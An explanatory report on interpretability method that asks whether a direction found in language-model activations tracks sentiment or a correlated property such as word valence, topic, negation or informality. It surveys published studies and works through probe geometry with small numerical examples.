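# Testing whether a direction in a language model represents sentiment or a correlated property

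## Sentiment directions and the claims made for them

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative evaluation, such as whether a review praises or pans a film. Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, are good at this even without being trained for it. Since 2017, researchers have looked inside these models for how they represent the evaluation, and some have reported that a single direction in the model's internal numbers carries most of it. But positive and negative texts also differ in other ways, and a direction that sorts them correctly may be tracking one of those other differences.

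### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. The list at one layer and position is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, an activation has 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space.

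A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Its reading on a text is the projection of the text's activation onto it, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The reading equals the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

The difference-of-means direction is the average activation for positive reviews minus the average for negative reviews, scaled to length 1. In a two-dimensional example, suppose two positive reviews have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two negative reviews have (−2, 1) and (0, −3). The positive average is (3, 2) and the negative average is (−1, −1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the activations onto this direction gives 3.8 and 3.4 for the positive reviews and −1.0 and −1.8 for the negative ones. A threshold of 1.1, halfway between the projected class averages,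 classifies all four correctly.

A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. The most common kind, logistic regression, computes a probability as 1/(1 + e^(−w·a)), where *a* is the activation and *w* is a list of weights, usually with a constant added to w·a. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The direction is *w* scaled to length one. In both methods, only the labels specify sentiment, so any other difference between the two sets of text also affects the direction.

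### The sentiment neuron

The first well-known candidate was a single unit, one coordinate of a network's state. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on over 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte at a time, updated a state of 4,096 units, and had only to predict the next byte. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the network's final state after each review, and when they inspected the weights they found one unit that did nearly all the work. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews from the IMDB website with 92.30% accuracy. All 4,096 units together reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that almost all the sentiment information in the model sat in one number. They also held the unit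 at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews came out mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. (Mostly: one sample from the negative setting opens with "Great little item.")

Later work found that sentiment could be read from units throughout the network's state, and that the sentiment neuron was just a convenient one to use. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed that neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels, and fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. They then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

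These two papers contradict each other less than they may seem to, because they tested different things. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier's inputs, which left the network unchanged, so they measured where in the network a classifier can read sentiment from. Radford and colleagues changed the running network by holding the unit at a fixed value, then examined the text it generated.

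Donnelly and Roegiest also appended the word "Wonderful" to every test review. On the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used the whole final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is about chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The classifier had learned to rely heavily on how a review ends, which matches the review's sentiment unless someone has altered the ending.

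### A direction fitted to film reviews

A unit is a direction along one coordinate axis, but a network's features need not align with the axes. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) therefore searched the residual stream of transformers for a direction of any orientation. Their revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, appeared at a workshop in 2024.

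Their training texts were tiny and artificial. Each followed a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. They used 8 verbs and 85 adjectives, 55 for fitting and 30 for testing. (The preprint's main text gives 30 positive and 30 negative training adjectives, but its appendix lists 31 and 24.) They recorded the activation at the adjective in each prompt and fitted a direction to these activations in five ways.

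| Method | What it computes | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average positive activation minus average negative activation | The gap between the average readings of the two classes |
| k-means | Two clusters, found without labels, and the line between their centres | Closeness of each activation to the centre of its own cluster |
| Logistic regression | The weights of a linear probe, scaled to length one | Probability assigned to the correct labels |
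| Principal components | The first principal component of all the activations, without labels | Spread of the readings |
| Distributed alignment search | A direction learned by gradient descent | Shift in the model's next-word prediction when positive and negative prompts trade components along the direction |

Distributed alignment search uses the model's output, while the other methods use only stored activations. The two methods that work without labels still depend on prior judgments about sentiment, because the researchers had already chosen words from the two ends of the scale and left out the middle. The largest difference among the activations was therefore likely to be the one they were looking for.

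The five directions can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 100% if two directions coincide and 0% if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the lowest similarity between any two was 72.6% (k-means and distributed alignment search, about 43 degrees apart) and the highest was 99.1% (difference of means and logistic regression, about 8 degrees apart). No method exceeded 2.4% with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret the five results as noisy approximations of one underlying direction. That is a fair reading for GPT-2 small, but methods fitted to the same adjectives would also agree on any other property that separated the two lists.

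In the 2024 version, Tigges and colleagues repeated the comparison in other models and found weaker agreement. The lowest agreement between two methods was 45.8% in Gemma 2B and 29.5% in StableLM 3B. The StableLM figure corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Both figures are far above chance, but two directions 73 degrees apart are hard to describe as the same direction with some noise.

A direction fitted to film adjectives might not work well on other text, so Tigges and colleagues also tested it on OpenWebText, a large scrape of web pages. They computed the first-layer direction's readings in GPT-2 small on tokens from this dataset, divided the range of readings into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. They asked GPT-4 to label each token, shown in a short context, as positive, neutral or negative. Tokens with high readings were mostly positive, tokens with low readings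 were mostly negative, and tokens in the wide middle range were neutral. When used as classifiers with cut-offs at the top and bottom 0.1% of readings, the directions agreed with GPT-4 on 78% (k-means) to 89% (logistic regression) of tokens.

Those percentages describe only the extremes, because the cut-offs exclude all but about one token in 500. The preprint reports only a "cursory" human check of GPT-4's labels. The 2024 version gives a different range for GPT-2 small, 80.8% to 90.5%, and lists the same five figures for Pythia-2.8b, a model from another family. Two models are unlikely to match to the decimal on all five methods, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

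GPT-4 may also have been labelling the associations of individual words rather than the sentiment of a text. The published illustrations of the direction include nouns such as "joy" and "misery", names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad, and medical words such as "remission" and "migraine". A sentence can mention a migraine without evaluating anything. At this early layer, the direction seems to respond to words' pleasant or unpleasant associations, which are closely related to the sentiment of a text but distinct from it.

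Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and from Pythia, a family of openly released research models. Some experiments were replicated in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. The models in the main experiments had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a model "has a sentiment direction" can mean that sentiment can be decoded from its activations, that a particular direction varies with sentiment and not with something else, or that the model uses that direction. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

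Decoding is the easiest claim to establish. It requires a probe that does well, compared with chance, on texts it has not seen. Tigges and colleagues' k-means direction classified held-out adjectives and verbs perfectly at most layers of GPT-2 small. On sentences about a traveller whose mood depended on an adverb, its accuracy was between 50% and 84% at every layer except the last, where it did worse than chance. Successful decoding shows that information about the label is present, but it does not single out a direction, as Donnelly and Roegiest's results with small random sets of units show.

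It is harder to show that a direction varies with *sentiment*, because of correlated properties, which are properties other than sentiment that are more common in one sentiment class of the data. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the second coordinate tracks how informal a text is and that the positive reviews were more informal. The fitted direction (0.8, 0.6) then gives substantial weight to informality. A very informal complaint at (−1, 5) gets a reading of 2.2, above the cut at 1.1, so the classifier labels it positive. Informality is only part of what this direction tracks. The extreme case is a proxy direction, which predicts sentiment only because it tracks a correlated property.

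High accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot expose a proxy direction, because the correlation holds there as well. The evidence has to come from texts that pull the two properties apart, so that sentiment changes while the rival stays put, or the reverse. The film-review template goes some of the way, since topic and grammar are the same in every prompt. But the adjectives themselves still differ in more than sentiment. The held-out list counts "modern" as positive and "ancient" as negative, and a direction that tracked nothing but age would get that pair right. (Tigges and colleagues did also test whether the reading flips when a sentence negates the word, which a fixed property of the word could not explain.)

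Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* that positive and negative examples from natural text often also differ in topic, wording and audience. They instead built matched pairs from 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome written in the same tone or for the same audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference in activations between the positive and negative versions gave a direction that closely matched the average differences from unseen events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For an individual pair, however, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, even though both versions described the same event. The rest varied partly with tone and audience.

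To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the component along that direction while the model runs, not just read stored activations. They also have to compare the effect on the model's output with the effect of changing random directions. Tigges and colleagues did this, and in some tests the change reversed the model's prediction.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a valence direction (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) lowered sentiment accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points in three language models, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The paper measured this accuracy with a separate logistic regression classifier, trained on unaltered activations from the same layer. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depended on the direction, but not whether the language model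 depended on it when predicting the next word.

Even if a model uses a direction, that does not show that the direction represents sentiment. It could represent a correlated property such as informality, which can also help a model predict the next word. If favourable words tend to follow chatty prose in the training text, pushing the model along an informality direction may well make its reviews more favourable, and the output alone would not distinguish this from steering by sentiment.

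## Properties that vary with sentiment in text

To show that a direction represents a property correlated with sentiment rather than sentiment itself, a researcher has to name the property it might track. This requires deciding what counts as sentiment, then listing the other ways in which positive and negative texts differ.

### What counts as sentiment

Many researchers do not explicitly define sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023), an overview of 38 reviews of the field, found an explicit definition in only seven of them. Another 20 implied a definition, and the remaining 11 gave a circular or uninformative one, or none.

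The word "sentiment" covers several things at once. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, separates valence from stance, which is an opinion about a target. He had three language models label 2,390 tweets about politicians, for which he already had human labels of support, opposition or no opinion. The models matched the human labels best when he asked for stance, worst when he asked for valence, and in between when he asked for "sentiment". Their sentiment labels matched their valence labels much more often than their stance labels. Burnham estimates that a researcher who wants opinions but asks for sentiment will get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. Tigges and colleagues also asked for "sentiment" without defining it when they had GPT-4 label tokens, so those labels may lean towards valence too.

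The valence of a text can depend on whose feelings are labeled and whether the label describes a mood or an opinion. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad (2016) gives the example of a politician who tweets about a rival's past misconduct. The politician's opinion is negative, but their mood may be joyful. Mohammad therefore proposes separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the main target, and how most people regard that target. He labels the speaker's emotional state "unknown" for "Mugabe killed millions during his rule" because the sentence contains no clue to it, whereas "Sorry to see Mugabe kill so many civilians" shows a negative attitude.

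A workable definition of sentiment for testing a direction is the author's expressed evaluation of a stated target, as labeled by readers following a written rule. The rule must specify how much text each label covers. "The camera is good, but the battery life is poor", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is positive about one feature, negative about another and mixed as a whole. The rule must also specify how to label sarcasm and neutral reports of terrible events. Film reviews are fairly easy to label because the target is the film, the label covers the whole review, and mixed reviews either get their own label or are excluded.

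Tigges and colleagues used several definitions of sentiment. They fitted their directions to the valence of words, using lists of adjectives. They then tested the directions on the evaluation in review phrases, as labelled by human readers, and on the mood of a character, using the sentences about a traveller whose mood depends on an adverb. These properties usually agree, so good results on all three may not show which one a direction tracks.

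### "Spielberg" and "enjoyable"

Ordinary text classifiers easily learn properties that merely correlate with sentiment. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. Its only inputs were word counts, so each word had a single weight that anyone could inspect. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". The name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, had a more strongly negative weight than "failure".

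Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help decide the label. "Enjoyable" is genuine by this definition, but "Spielberg" is spurious, because a review of a Spielberg film can be negative and the name doesn't make it any less so. Two people applied the definition to words with large weights and agreed on 96% of them across the study's datasets. For the film reviews, they judged 174 words genuine and 90 spurious.

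The researchers also tried to automate the test. For each sentence *s* that contained a given word, they took up to five words on either side and searched for the most similar context, *s*\*, in a sentence without the word. If y is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, the estimated effect of the word is the average of y(*s*) − y(*s*\*). "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so the difference is 2. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both came from positive sentences, so the difference is 0.

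The averages alone did not separate genuine words from spurious ones well, partly because many sentences have no close match. Wang and Culotta did better by training a second classifier on features of the matches, such as how similar the contexts were. Given one spurious and one genuine word from the film reviews, it ranked the spurious one as more suspect about 78% of the time. That makes it useful for screening a long list, but a person's judgement still determines which words count as spurious.

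Removing the suspect words improved the film-review classifier by up to 20% on sentences where those words mislead it, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg". It made the classifier about 20% worse on sentences where the words help, and because there were more of those, overall performance fell. A researcher who chose between the two versions using ordinary test data would therefore keep the one that relies on directors' names. The same could happen with a direction fitted to a language model's activations, which also contain information about names.

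### Other differences between praise and complaint

The most obvious property that correlates with a text's sentiment is the valence of its individual words. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) notes that "a positive word is not the same as a positive text". "No more problems since I installed it" is praise despite the word "problems", and "I wanted to love this film" is a complaint despite the word "love". According to *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), "problems" can predict a positive label because it appears in phrases such as "without any problems". A direction fitted to single adjectives is especially likely to track the valence of words, and a heading in Tigges and colleagues' preprint describes their directions as capturing "lexical sentiment".

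A direction that doesn't reflect negation gives "The film is good" and "The film is not good" the same score. Complaints contain more "not"s, so a direction that tracks negation instead of sentiment could classify those two sentences correctly, but it would misclassify "The film is not bad". Tigges and colleagues found that the score on "fail" in "You never fail" changed from negative to positive in later layers of GPT-2 small. Neither the valence of "fail" nor a count of negations would explain that change.

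Topic can correlate with sentiment, much as "spielberg" does. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Sentences such as "The pizza was greasy" and "The sushi was delicious" would separate topic from sentiment in that data. Separating them is harder in news, where the topic itself can be good or bad. For example, "The inquiry into the famine was excellent" praises the inquiry, but its subject is grim. *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) reports that the task of labelling newspaper articles was unclear when it did not separate good and bad news from opinion, support and criticism.

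Emotional intensity, or arousal, can be mistaken for sentiment when it is higher in one class than in the other. If complaints in a dataset are mostly angry and praise is mostly mild, a direction that represents arousal will separate them. "I left the cinema thrilled" and "I left the cinema gloomy" reverse this pattern, because the positive sentence has the higher arousal. Arousal differs from the strength of an evaluation. "Superb" is more positive than "decent", and a graded labelling rule would count that difference as sentiment.

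Tone and register may not match sentiment either. "I would respectfully suggest that the central proof does not hold" is polite but negative, and "Damn, that's a good proof" is coarse but positive. *Peer Reviewing Revisited* (2019) makes this distinction for comments on scientific papers. Sentiment-analysis tools look at whether a reviewer's wording is positive or polite, but the researchers wanted to know whether the point itself was favourable.

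Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, so a direction may partly track word frequency. A test can separate the two by comparing "The film was sublime" with "The film was bad", where the positive word is rarer, but not by comparing "good" with "abysmal", where it is more common. Text length may also vary with sentiment, if unhappy customers write more. To separate length from sentiment, a test can include short complaints such as "Avoid." and longer praise such as "I have seen it four times, twice with my parents, and would happily go again tomorrow." When Tigges and colleagues swapped components between Treebank phrases, they paired phrases with equal numbers of tokens to line up the sentiment words, which also kept length from differing within a pair.

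A text can also express the feelings of people other than its author. The character is unhappy and the reviewer pleased in "The villain's misery is a delight to watch", while the character is cheerful and the reviewer annoyed in "The heroine's constant good cheer is unbearable". The reader's feelings may differ from both, and a sad film that makes its audience cry can get glowing reviews.

The last candidate is the word that the model is about to output. In some of their tests, Tigges and colleagues placed "Review Sentiment:" after a review and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. A direction at that point might track the next word rather than the review's sentiment. To separate the two, a researcher can give the model the same review under two instructions, the usual one and one that asks for "Negative" if the reviewer liked the film. Directions fitted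 to stored activations at an adjective are less likely to track the model's answer, since the next token there is a comma. Distributed alignment search is more likely to find a direction that does, because it chooses the direction that most changes the model's output.

### Rivals and ingredients

Some of these properties are irrelevant to a text's evaluation, while others help determine it. Replacing Spielberg's name in a review doesn't change the verdict, but deleting "not" usually reverses it. The value along a sentiment direction should therefore change when deleting "not" reverses the verdict, but should stay the same when the name is replaced.

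Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish the ways a feature can relate to a label. The probability of necessity is how often the label would change if the feature were different, among texts that have both. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither. For "Spielberg" and a positive label, both are near zero. For "not" and a negative label, necessity is high and sufficiency is low, because "not" makes a sentence negative only when combined with certain other words. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review is likely to make it positive, so that phrase has high sufficiency.

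Correlations alone cannot distinguish sentiment from properties that vary with it. Eisenstein's paper illustrates this with a model of review sentences, each containing a target, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews say "is great" and 10% say "isn't terrible", while 70% of negative reviews say "is terrible" and 30% say "isn't great". Negation then appears in 10% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, and positive adjectives appear in 90% and 30%. Negation and the adjective both predict the label, and editing either one changes it. Both correlations would vanish only if positive and negative reviews each used negation half the time, and even then a single edit would reverse the label.

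*Competency Problems* (2021) takes the stricter position that no word should reveal the answer by itself, so a test of whether a system understands how language expresses sentiment should control even for "amazing". Eisenstein objects that real text is almost never balanced in this way, and that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the subject. In his example, the sentiment of a film review is not independent of the actors' names, because good actors get better reviews, but swapping the name in a given review should not change its sentiment.

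Eisenstein's standard is more useful for testing a direction. It implies that changing a name, the length or the register of a text should barely change the reading, as long as the verdict stays the same. The reading should respond to word valence and negation in combination, and a direction that responds to only one of them captures only part of sentiment. A character's mood is a rival property if the label records the reviewer's verdict, but it is the property to measure if the label records how the character feels.

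### Walt Disney World and Assad

The same distinctions apply to the names in Tigges and colleagues' illustrations, which include Walt Disney World, Mitt Romney and, in the fragment "overturn Bashar Assad", the former Syrian president. When a sentence only reports something, a strong reading on a name is an error under the author's-evaluation rule, but it could be correct under the last of Mohammad's questions, which asks how most people regard the target. The reading could also reflect only an association the model learned because the name often appears near words for war or holidays.

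Association seems the most likely explanation here. In the first layer, the model has had little chance to use the surrounding words, so the readings can hardly depend on what the author thinks of Assad. The question is more open in later layers. Tigges and colleagues found that, in short stories about characters who love or hate parties, Pythia-2.8b gathers information about a character's likes and dislikes at the later mention of the character's name. A strong reading at a name in later layers might therefore reflect what the text has said about the person. Putting the same name into sentences of praise and of condemnation would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the reading would change sign if it reflected the text but persist if it came from association.

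### One axis or two

This report has so far treated sentiment as a single direction from negative to positive, but a model might instead have separate directions for positive and negative. Tigges and colleagues argue that this distinction is not well defined, because they also find a direction for "valenced words", meaning words that carry any evaluation, good or bad. If *x* is that direction and *y* is the direction from negative to positive, then *x* + *y* represents positive and *x* − *y* represents negative. Conversely, a positive direction *p* and a negative direction *n* give *x* = (*p* + *n*)/2 and *y* = (*p* − *n*)/2, so both pairs describe the same plane.

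If "superb" lies at (1, 1), "dreadful" at (1, −1) and "rectangular" at (0, 0) on perpendicular axes *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is 2, 0 and 0 for the three words, so it detects positive words. Similarly, *x* − *y* is 0, 2 and 0, so it detects negative words. The geometry does not favour either the original axes or these two detectors as a description of the words.

The plane still matters when researchers choose texts. The sentence about the camera and its battery might lie at (1, 0), with a lot of evaluation but no overall polarity. It has the same polarity as "rectangular", so a researcher who uses only the polarity axis will confuse mixed texts with neutral ones.

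A similar problem can arise when fitting a direction. The difference between "superb" and "dreadful" is (0, 2), which is pure polarity because the valenced-word component cancels. That component doesn't cancel when a researcher compares positive texts with neutral ones. If it is three times as large as the polarity component, positive texts lie at (3, 1), negative ones at (3, −1) and neutral ones at (0, 0). The fitted direction then points along (3, 1) and gives readings of about 3.2 for positive texts, 2.5 for negative texts and 0 for neutral ones. It would separate positive from neutral texts perfectly but mostly track whether a text evaluates anything.

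Tigges and colleagues offer some evidence that one dimension is enough to represent sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping a single component between paired Treebank phrases reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases. When distributed alignment search could use more dimensions, the figure fell to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, which suggests that the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the film-review templates. But this experiment was a poor way to look for the valenced-word axis, because positive and negative texts are both valenced, and swapping their components along that axis would have changed little.

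### Where the predictions differ

For each property, the table lists a kind of text on which a sentiment direction and a direction for that property should give opposite readings. Sentiment here means the author's evaluation. Where a property could correlate with either sentiment class, the first column shows which one.

| Property | Text that separates it from sentiment | Reading if the direction tracks sentiment | Reading if it tracks the property |
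|---|---|---|---|
| Word valence | Praise in unpleasant words, such as "no more problems" | Positive | Negative |
| Topic or name, where it usually attracts praise | A harsh review of a film by an admired director | Negative | Positive |
| Negation, where complaints contain more of it | Praise in the form of a denial, such as "not bad at all" | Positive | Negative |
| Arousal, where complaints are angrier | A calm, disappointed review | Negative | Positive |
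| Tone, where praise is more polite | A courteous rejection | Negative | Positive |
| Word frequency, where praise uses commoner words | A complaint in everyday words | Negative | Positive |
| Text length, where complaints run longer | A one-word complaint | Negative | Positive |
| A character's feelings | Praise for the portrayal of a miserable character | Positive | Negative |
| The label word | A favourable review, with instructions to answer "Negative" for praise | Positive | Negative |

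## How a fitted direction absorbs a correlated property

A direction fitted to reviews in which praise is mostly informal captures informality as well as sentiment. A simple model of an activation shows how much each contributes to the direction, and when informality contributes more than sentiment.

### Two properties in one activation

Suppose that every activation *h* is a sum of two contributions and some noise:

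*h* = *sa* + *cb* + noise

Here *s* is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and *c* is +1 for an informal text and −1 for a formal one. Positive sentiment adds the vector *a* to the activation, and informality adds *b*. If |*b*| is twice |*a*|, a change of register moves the activation twice as far as a change of sentiment. The texts are split evenly between positive and negative, and also between informal and formal. The correlation between *s* and *c* is *r*, so the two agree in a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the texts, which is 75% at *r* = 0.5 and 95% at *r* = 0.9. The rest, such as formal praise or an informal complaint, are conflict texts.

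Among positive texts, *s* is always 1 and *c* averages *r*, so their average activation is *a* + *rb*. The average for negative texts is −*a* − *rb*, so half the difference between the two averages is *a* + *rb*. This correctly describes how positive and negative texts differ on average in this dataset, but it includes *rb* as well as *a*.

If *a* and *b* are at right angles, projecting a text onto *a* + *rb* gives |*a*|² + *r*|*b*|² for a positive informal text and |*a*|² − *r*|*b*|² for a positive formal one. The probe therefore gets conflict texts wrong whenever *r*|*b*|² exceeds |*a*|². Scaling the direction to length one would not change this, because it multiplies every projection by the same positive factor. The length of *b* is squared because *b* contributes to both the fitted direction and the text's representation.

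If |*a*| = 1, |*b*| = 2 and there is no noise, the probe misclassifies conflict texts whenever the correlation is above 0.25. At 0.25, sentiment and informality agree in only 62.5% of texts. At *r* = 0.9, the probe's output is 4.6 for a positive informal text and −2.6 for a positive formal one. It is 95% accurate on data like its training data but wrong on every conflict text. A probe along *a* alone would be 100% accurate on both.

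A correlated property twice as strong as sentiment is less contrived than it may sound. In Du and colleagues' matched pairs, everything other than the shared sentiment direction made up two to five times as much of the squared length of a typical difference as that direction did. That remainder covers many properties, and their effects can add up, because half the difference of means is *a* plus the sum of all their *r*·*b* terms. Suppose a hundred properties are at right angles to sentiment and to one another, and each is as strong as sentiment but correlated with it at only 0.1. Together they contribute a vector as long as *a*, which turns the fitted direction 45 degrees away from sentiment, even though each correlation is too small to notice.

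Research on truth shows that a probe trained on one property can appear to detect another that correlates with it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-2 activations, using non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and then used the probes to sort true statements from false ones. The probes were accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be the improbable ones.

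### Dividing by the within-class spread

The difference of means doesn't account for how much texts with the same label differ from one another. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier, accounts for this by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a table of how the coordinates vary, separately and together, among texts with the same label. In the two-property model with *a* and *b* at right angles, this divides the component of the difference along each direction by the within-class variance along that direction.

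Suppose that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Along *a*, texts with the same label differ only by noise, so the variance is 1. Along *b*, they also differ because some are informal and some formal, which adds (1 − *r*²)|*b*|². The discriminant's weight on *b* is therefore

*r* / (1 + (1 − *r*²)|*b*|²)

against a weight of 1 on *a*. The table gives the results for |*a*| = 1 and |*b*| = 2. The accuracies assume that the noise follows a normal distribution.

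| Correlation | Direction | Weight on *b* | Average reading of positive conflict texts | Accuracy on data like its own | Accuracy on conflict texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Difference of means | 0.50 | −1.0 | 80% | 24% |
| 0.5 | Linear discriminant | 0.125 | +0.5 | 87% | 69% |
| 0.9 | Difference of means | 0.90 | −2.6 | 94% | 10% |
| 0.9 | Linear discriminant | 0.51 | −1.0 | 95% | 23% |
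| Either | *a* alone | 0 | +1.0 | 84% | 84% |

At *r* = 0.5 the discriminant classifies conflict texts correctly on average, but the difference of means doesn't. At *r* = 0.9 both fail. The discriminant can correct for informality only to the extent that informality varies among texts with the same label. This variation shrinks as the correlation rises, and the term 1 − *r*² falls from 0.75 at *r* = 0.5 to 0.19 at *r* = 0.9. With these lengths, the discriminant starts to misclassify conflict texts at a correlation of about 0.72. At *r* = 1 there are no conflict texts, the discriminant's weights on *a* and *b* are equal, and no method could separate the two properties using the texts alone.

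In the column of ordinary accuracies, both contaminated directions beat the pure sentiment direction by about ten percentage points at *r* = 0.9. The noise makes sentiment hard to read and informality is good evidence about the label, so a classifier that uses both does better than one that uses sentiment alone. The discriminant is therefore working as intended. As with Wang and Culotta's classifiers, a comparison on ordinary test data would favour a contaminated direction over the pure one.

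The discriminant puts less weight on *b* when there is less noise. At *r* = 0.9, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers that weight from 0.51 to about 0.01, and positive conflict texts then score +0.95 on average. The difference of means doesn't improve, because it doesn't depend on the noise.

Logistic regression makes much the same correction as the discriminant. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two find the same direction given unlimited data and classes with equal covariance. The match is approximate in the two-property model because each class forms two clusters, one formal and one informal, instead of one.

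### When the two directions are not at right angles

In a real model, the vectors for sentiment and informality need not be at right angles. Half the difference of means is still *a* + *rb*, but a positive conflict text now reads

|*a*|² − *r*|*b*|² − (1 − *r*)(*a*·*b*)

where *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of their coordinates, positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. With the same lengths as before, an angle of 120 degrees raises the correlation at which the difference of means starts to fail from 0.25 to 0.4. An angle of 60 degrees lowers it to zero.

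At 60 degrees with no correlation (*r* = 0), the difference of means is exactly *a*, so the fit finds the right direction. But informality also moves activations along *a*. A positive formal text therefore has a reading of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a negative informal one, which makes the reading useless on conflict texts.

The linear discriminant handles this case better because its direction tilts away from informality, which cancels the leak. With unit noise, its weights are *a* − 0.2*b*, about 23 degrees away from *a*. Positive conflict texts score an average of +0.6 along this direction.

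A wrong reading on a conflict text has two possible causes. The fit may have mixed *b* into the direction, or the direction may be *a* itself and the model's representation of informality may have a component along it. Removing the correlation from the data fixes only the first problem.

### Weights and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings encountered the same problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from data, from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus interference such as a heartbeat, and a second records only the interference. To recover the signal, a classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor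 gets as large a weight as the first, but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal appears only in the first sensor.

In a second example, two classes have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs between them. Within each class, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The linear discriminant's weights are then proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which is uninformative on its own, as on the first. This weighting helps, since the weighted sum correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

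Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert weights into a pattern. For a single extracted signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the data multiplied by the weights, which is the covariance of each channel with the extracted signal. In the example, the covariance matrix over both classes together has 3.27 and 0.15 on the diagonal and −0.30 off the diagonal. Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives the pattern (2.67, 0), which correctly assigns the whole signal to the first channel.

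In a simulation with 64 channels and a distractor six times as large as the signal, converting logistic regression weights to patterns gave correlations of 0.96 or more with the true pattern. The raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used to keep them small or sparse. Sparse weights look tidier, but they don't show that the signal is confined to a few channels, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many.

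The weights of a probe on a language model specify how to combine coordinates to predict the label, while the pattern describes how activations change with the label. People usually mean the pattern when they speak of a model's sentiment direction. The two can differ even when nothing in the data correlates with sentiment, as *a* and *a* − 0.2*b* did above. Marks and Tegmark describe the same situation for truth. If an unrelated feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from that feature, while the difference of means still gives the truth direction.

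Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They fitted directions to true and false statements about which country a city is in, then added or subtracted those directions inside the model while it judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements just as it treats true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse, whereas logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19. The two probes classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, so accuracy would not have revealed this difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly vanished (0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means, 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression), so its size depends on the model.

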